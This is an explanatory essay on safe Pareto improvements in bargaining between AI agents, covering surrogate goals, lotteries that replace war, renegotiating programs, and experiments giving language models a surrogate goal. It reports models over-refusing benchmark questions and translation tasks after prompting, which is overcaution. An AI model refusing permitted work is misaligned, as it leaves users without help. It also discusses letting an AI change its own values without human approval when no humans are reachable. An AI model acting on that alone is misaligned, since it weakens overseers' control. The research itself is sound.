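If the agent pays half the time, Alice gains $250 on average with either threat. Bob loses $5,500 on average if she uses the button and $500 if she burns money. The goal removes the harm to Bob from threats that fail, but it doesn't stop extortion, since the agent still pays as often as before.

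A policy of refusing all threats would leave Alice with less, so she would have a reason to resist it, for instance by committing first. A surrogate goal leaves her no worse off. Bob also doesn't need to work out whether she is likely to threaten him, as he would if he wanted to offer her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

But Alice has to believe that the goal is real. Bob loses nothing when she burns her money, so he would gain by building an agent that only pretends to care. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is pretending and would ignore her threat. She then expects the agent to pay 45% of the time, and threatening to burn $500 is worth $175 to her on average. The button is still worth $250, so she uses that instead.

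Bob could compensate her for the doubt by making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out. If his agent reacts to the burning of $360 as it would to the button, she expects $252 and prefers to burn money. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) allows for such a discount. However, cheaper threats are worth making even when the agent complies less often. A threat that risks $360 is profitable if the agent complies more than about 26% of the time, compared with 33% for the button. If Bob's agent was deterring threats by paying just under a third of the time, it would now have to pay less than about 26% of the time.

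Even if Alice trusts the agent completely, she has no reason to prefer burning $500 to pressing the button. A tiny discount would give her one. Alternatively, Bob could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to a threat to press the button. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this could hurt him if Alice ignored the surrogate goal out of incompetence, because his agent would then refuse real threats more often than he wanted.

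### Honouring the result of a simulated war

Ann and Ben can also change what happens after talks fail, without changing their agents' goals. They bargain as they would have anyway, but if they don't reach a deal, they honour the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a version in which a lottery gives each side the disputed territory with the probability that it would have won the war.

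In the earlier dispute over territory worth 100, a strong Ben would win a war 70% of the time. Fighting is worth 60 to him and 20 to Ann. The lottery is worth 70 to him and 30 to her, because each avoids losing 10 in a war.

Ann and Ben have to keep bargaining as if failure would lead to war. If Ben offers Ann 25, she would accept it to avoid a war worth only 20 to her. With the lottery, she would be tempted to refuse, because the lottery is worth 30 to her on average. Ben would then get 70 on average instead of the 75 he would have kept, so he would do better to reject the arrangement.

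They must also accept the odds. If Ann thinks she would win half the time, she expects 40 from a real war, which is better than a 30% chance of the territory. A trusted simulation could settle the disagreement, but it might need military secrets as inputs, and each side would want protection before handing those over.

The result also has to be binding. If Ann loses the lottery, she has nothing, and starting a real war would still be worth 20 to her. DiGiovanni mentions single combat and counting coup, in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy, as imperfect historical precedents. Agents may have less trouble honouring the result if they can bind themselves more firmly than armies could.

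### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues study improvements in program games, where each player's program can read the other's. In their example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting for their principals, Ann and Ben. The two meet only if both assistants pick the same one of three slots, and otherwise each gets 0. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben, Slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Ben, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

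Ann may submit a program that always picks Slot 1 because she thinks Ben's program will probably give way when it reads hers. If Ben makes the same guess about her, neither program gives way and they don't meet. Both players chose what was best given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. DiGiovanni and colleagues allow for such mistakes, which a Nash equilibrium analysis would exclude.

A renegotiation program keeps the player's original program as its default and adds a second stage.

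```
RenegotiationBot(opponent):
    if opponent is not a renegotiation program:
        play my default against opponent
    else:
        work out what our two defaults would do
        if we both name the same improvement on that result:
            play my part in the improvement
        else:
            play my part in that result
```

If both programs name Slot 3 as the improvement on missing each other, the principals meet and get 1 each.

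Ann risks little by adding this stage. She gets what her default would have got her if Ben's program doesn't renegotiate or specifies a different improvement, and at least as much if both programs specify the same one. This assumes she is certain that Ben's program won't treat hers worse just because hers is set up to renegotiate.

But the original dispute can return in the second stage. Ann might accept only Slot 1 as an improvement, and Ben only Slot 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem.

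DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by having each program list all the outcomes it would accept in place of a failed one. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the failed outcome stands. The players must use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because either could get the same result under a different rule by adjusting its list.

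With such programs, each player gets at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. In the meeting game, Slots 1 and 2 are the efficient outcomes, and the less favoured player gets 1 in each. So both are guaranteed 1, as much as they would get by giving in completely. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the programs would otherwise miss each other, so that both players get 0.
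2. Ann considers adding outcomes to her list in which she gets at least 1 and Ben gets exactly 1. He could have had 1 by giving in, so the offer gives him no reason to bargain harder.
3. If Ben's program accepts none of these outcomes, nothing changes. If it accepts one, Ann does at least as well as before.
4. Ben can reason the same way about outcomes in which he gets at least 1 and Ann gets exactly 1. Both lists then contain the outcome where each gets 1.

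Ann's list has to depend on Ben's program. If she offered Slot 3 to everybody, the rule might pick it even when her opponent would have accepted an outcome that was better for her and worse for the opponent.

The second step also relies on Ann being certain that, if she adds these outcomes, Ben's program will change its own list only by adding some of them too. The proof further assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, submit their programs at the same time and can read the code exactly.

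The guarantee can be worth very little. When two players divide 100 and either could take everything, each player's lowest efficient payoff is 0, which is also what they get from a clash. If a clash instead leaves each player with -50, the guarantee spares them that loss. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that a better guarantee isn't available in general, because players with certain beliefs may refuse to go beyond this guarantee, even after repeated renegotiation.

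DiGiovanni has since acknowledged a flaw in the method. The program offers the fallback to any opponent that uses this kind of renegotiation, so an opponent can demand more in the second stage with little to lose. Offering the fallback only to opponents that don't demand more in this way seems to solve the problem, but he says the solution still needs to be formally checked.

### Surrogate goals in language models

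Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money.

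The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. Ideally, the modified model would give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one. The score is the squared difference between these two rates, averaged over the scenarios. A score of 0 would be perfect, and 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about three percentage points.

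They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, a second query translates the threat into an ordinary one, and a third query answers the translation.
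- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, but with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

The three queries share no context, so the model answers the threat without access to the surrogate version. With access, it might refuse more often because the threat was harmless to its user, which would give threateners a reason to go back to ordinary threats.

Fine-tuning matched the target best, followed closely by the three-step method, and prompting did much worse. Prompting also changed the responses to ordinary threats, which the other two methods left almost unchanged.

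An agent with this goal might also protect money when nobody is threatening anyone, for example by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. To check for this, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios without threats in which the agent could stop money from burning. Some were deliberately tricky, such as a bush fire "threatening" a house with money in it.

| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Rough change in behaviour outside threats |
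|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with step-by-step reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Prompting, without reasoning | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Prompting also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, because it passes scenarios without a surrogate threat to the model unchanged. One exception was GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers.

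The models were old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. They included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the researchers had done the fine-tuning two years earlier. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better, so the gap between the methods could be smaller now.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the target trivial to hit. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers rewrote the basic instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour. So the results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but not that it handles either kind well.

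No threatener took part in the experiment, so it couldn't show whether a real one would find the goal credible and switch to burning money. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could also answer negative advertising with its own campaign. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burned money would be.

### When a softer failure invites harder bargaining

Making the clash in the division game less harmful left both players worse off, because they then committed a third of the time instead of a fifth. If they had kept committing a fifth of the time, their average payoff would have risen from 48 to 48.8.

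Insurers face the same problem when people take more risks because they are insured. Ann can protect herself by taking part in an improvement only if it doesn't lead Ben to demand more. DiGiovanni's agenda, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, offers two ways to make this condition precise:

- **Participation independence** means that Ben's demands are the same as if Ann had not taken part.
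- **Foreknowledge independence** means that Ben's demands are the same as if he had known, before setting them, that Ann would not take part.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second.

| Situation | Ben demands |
|---|---|
| Ann takes part | 60 |
| Ann doesn't take part, but Ben expected her to | 60 |
| Ben knew in advance that Ann wouldn't take part | 50 |

Because Ben demands 60 whether or not Ann takes part, participation independence guarantees that she does no worse by taking part than by declining. But Ben chose 60 because he expected a failure to be mild. If Ann turns out to be unable to take part, he still makes the higher demand and the conflict is real. In the division game, suppose two players each commit a third of the time because they expect a mild clash. If the clash instead destroys everything, they average only 44.4 each, which is less than if they had never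 known about safe Pareto improvements.

This seems a good reason to want foreknowledge independence, at least when the other side might not take part. DiGiovanni is less sure of the exact argument for it, and whether agents need it is still an open question.

It is also harder to achieve, because an agent's principal may make relevant decisions long before any negotiation. Oesterheld has worried about someone who plans to hand his resources to an AI system in 20 years and trains his systems differently in the meantime because he knows that a surrogate goal will protect him. Bob, for instance, might train his agent to refuse more often because refusals will no longer hurt him. If Alice notices, she will no longer see the surrogate goal as neutral. Bob can avoid this by giving the agent the surrogate goal first and letting it make later decisions about threats, because it will then set its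 demands as if it had something to lose.

### Staying out

Ben could also stay out of the arrangement and bargain harder, reasoning that someone who prepares for failure must fear it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists signalling aggressiveness among the reasons an agent might opt out. Ann's best answer is to offer a fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder against people who prepare for failure. An opponent who does bargain harder then loses the fallback that made doing so seem safe.

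This works if Ben pays attention to the details of her policy. But if he worries that she designed those details to manipulate him, he may look only at whether she uses safe Pareto improvements at all. If he then bargains harder against everyone who uses them, her condition won't change his mind. DiGiovanni counts this among the unresolved objections to his theory.

Ann may also be unable to check whether her condition is met. She would need to know what Ben would have demanded if she had declined, which she never observes. In a program game, she can work this out from his code. In other settings, a surrogate goal might be easier to verify. If Bob leaves everything to his agent, Alice may only need to check that the agent has the goal.

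Oesterheld has raised a different objection, that an improvement on the default isn't necessarily the best choice. Bob does better with an agent that has a surrogate goal than with the same agent without one, but he might do better still with an agent that refuses all threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to answer this by starting from any program a player might choose. If Bob prefers a program that always refuses, he can make that his default and add renegotiation to it.

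### Commitments that rule these methods out

An agent in a commitment race may bind itself to an unconditional demand before it has considered any of these methods. A sensible safety rule can also keep an agent from using them. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach any humans. He thinks this would add very little risk, though it relies on the system to judge correctly whether a change qualifies.

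The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to test whether current models would make such mistakes. It aims to find out whether they endorse commitments that needlessly rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), including when a user asks for such commitments, and whether they look for alternatives before a high-stakes decision. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for these tests and describes what would count as an unambiguous failure. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on this initial work. In his agenda, DiGiovanni predicts that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it will be hard to know how much they reveal about future systems.

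When using models for research, he has found them mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. A tester could ask a model to draft an irrevocable mandate for a negotiator, then check whether the draft leaves room for a less harmful fallback. Repeating the request with a short explanation of safe Pareto improvements would help show whether the model had overlooked the idea or rejected it.
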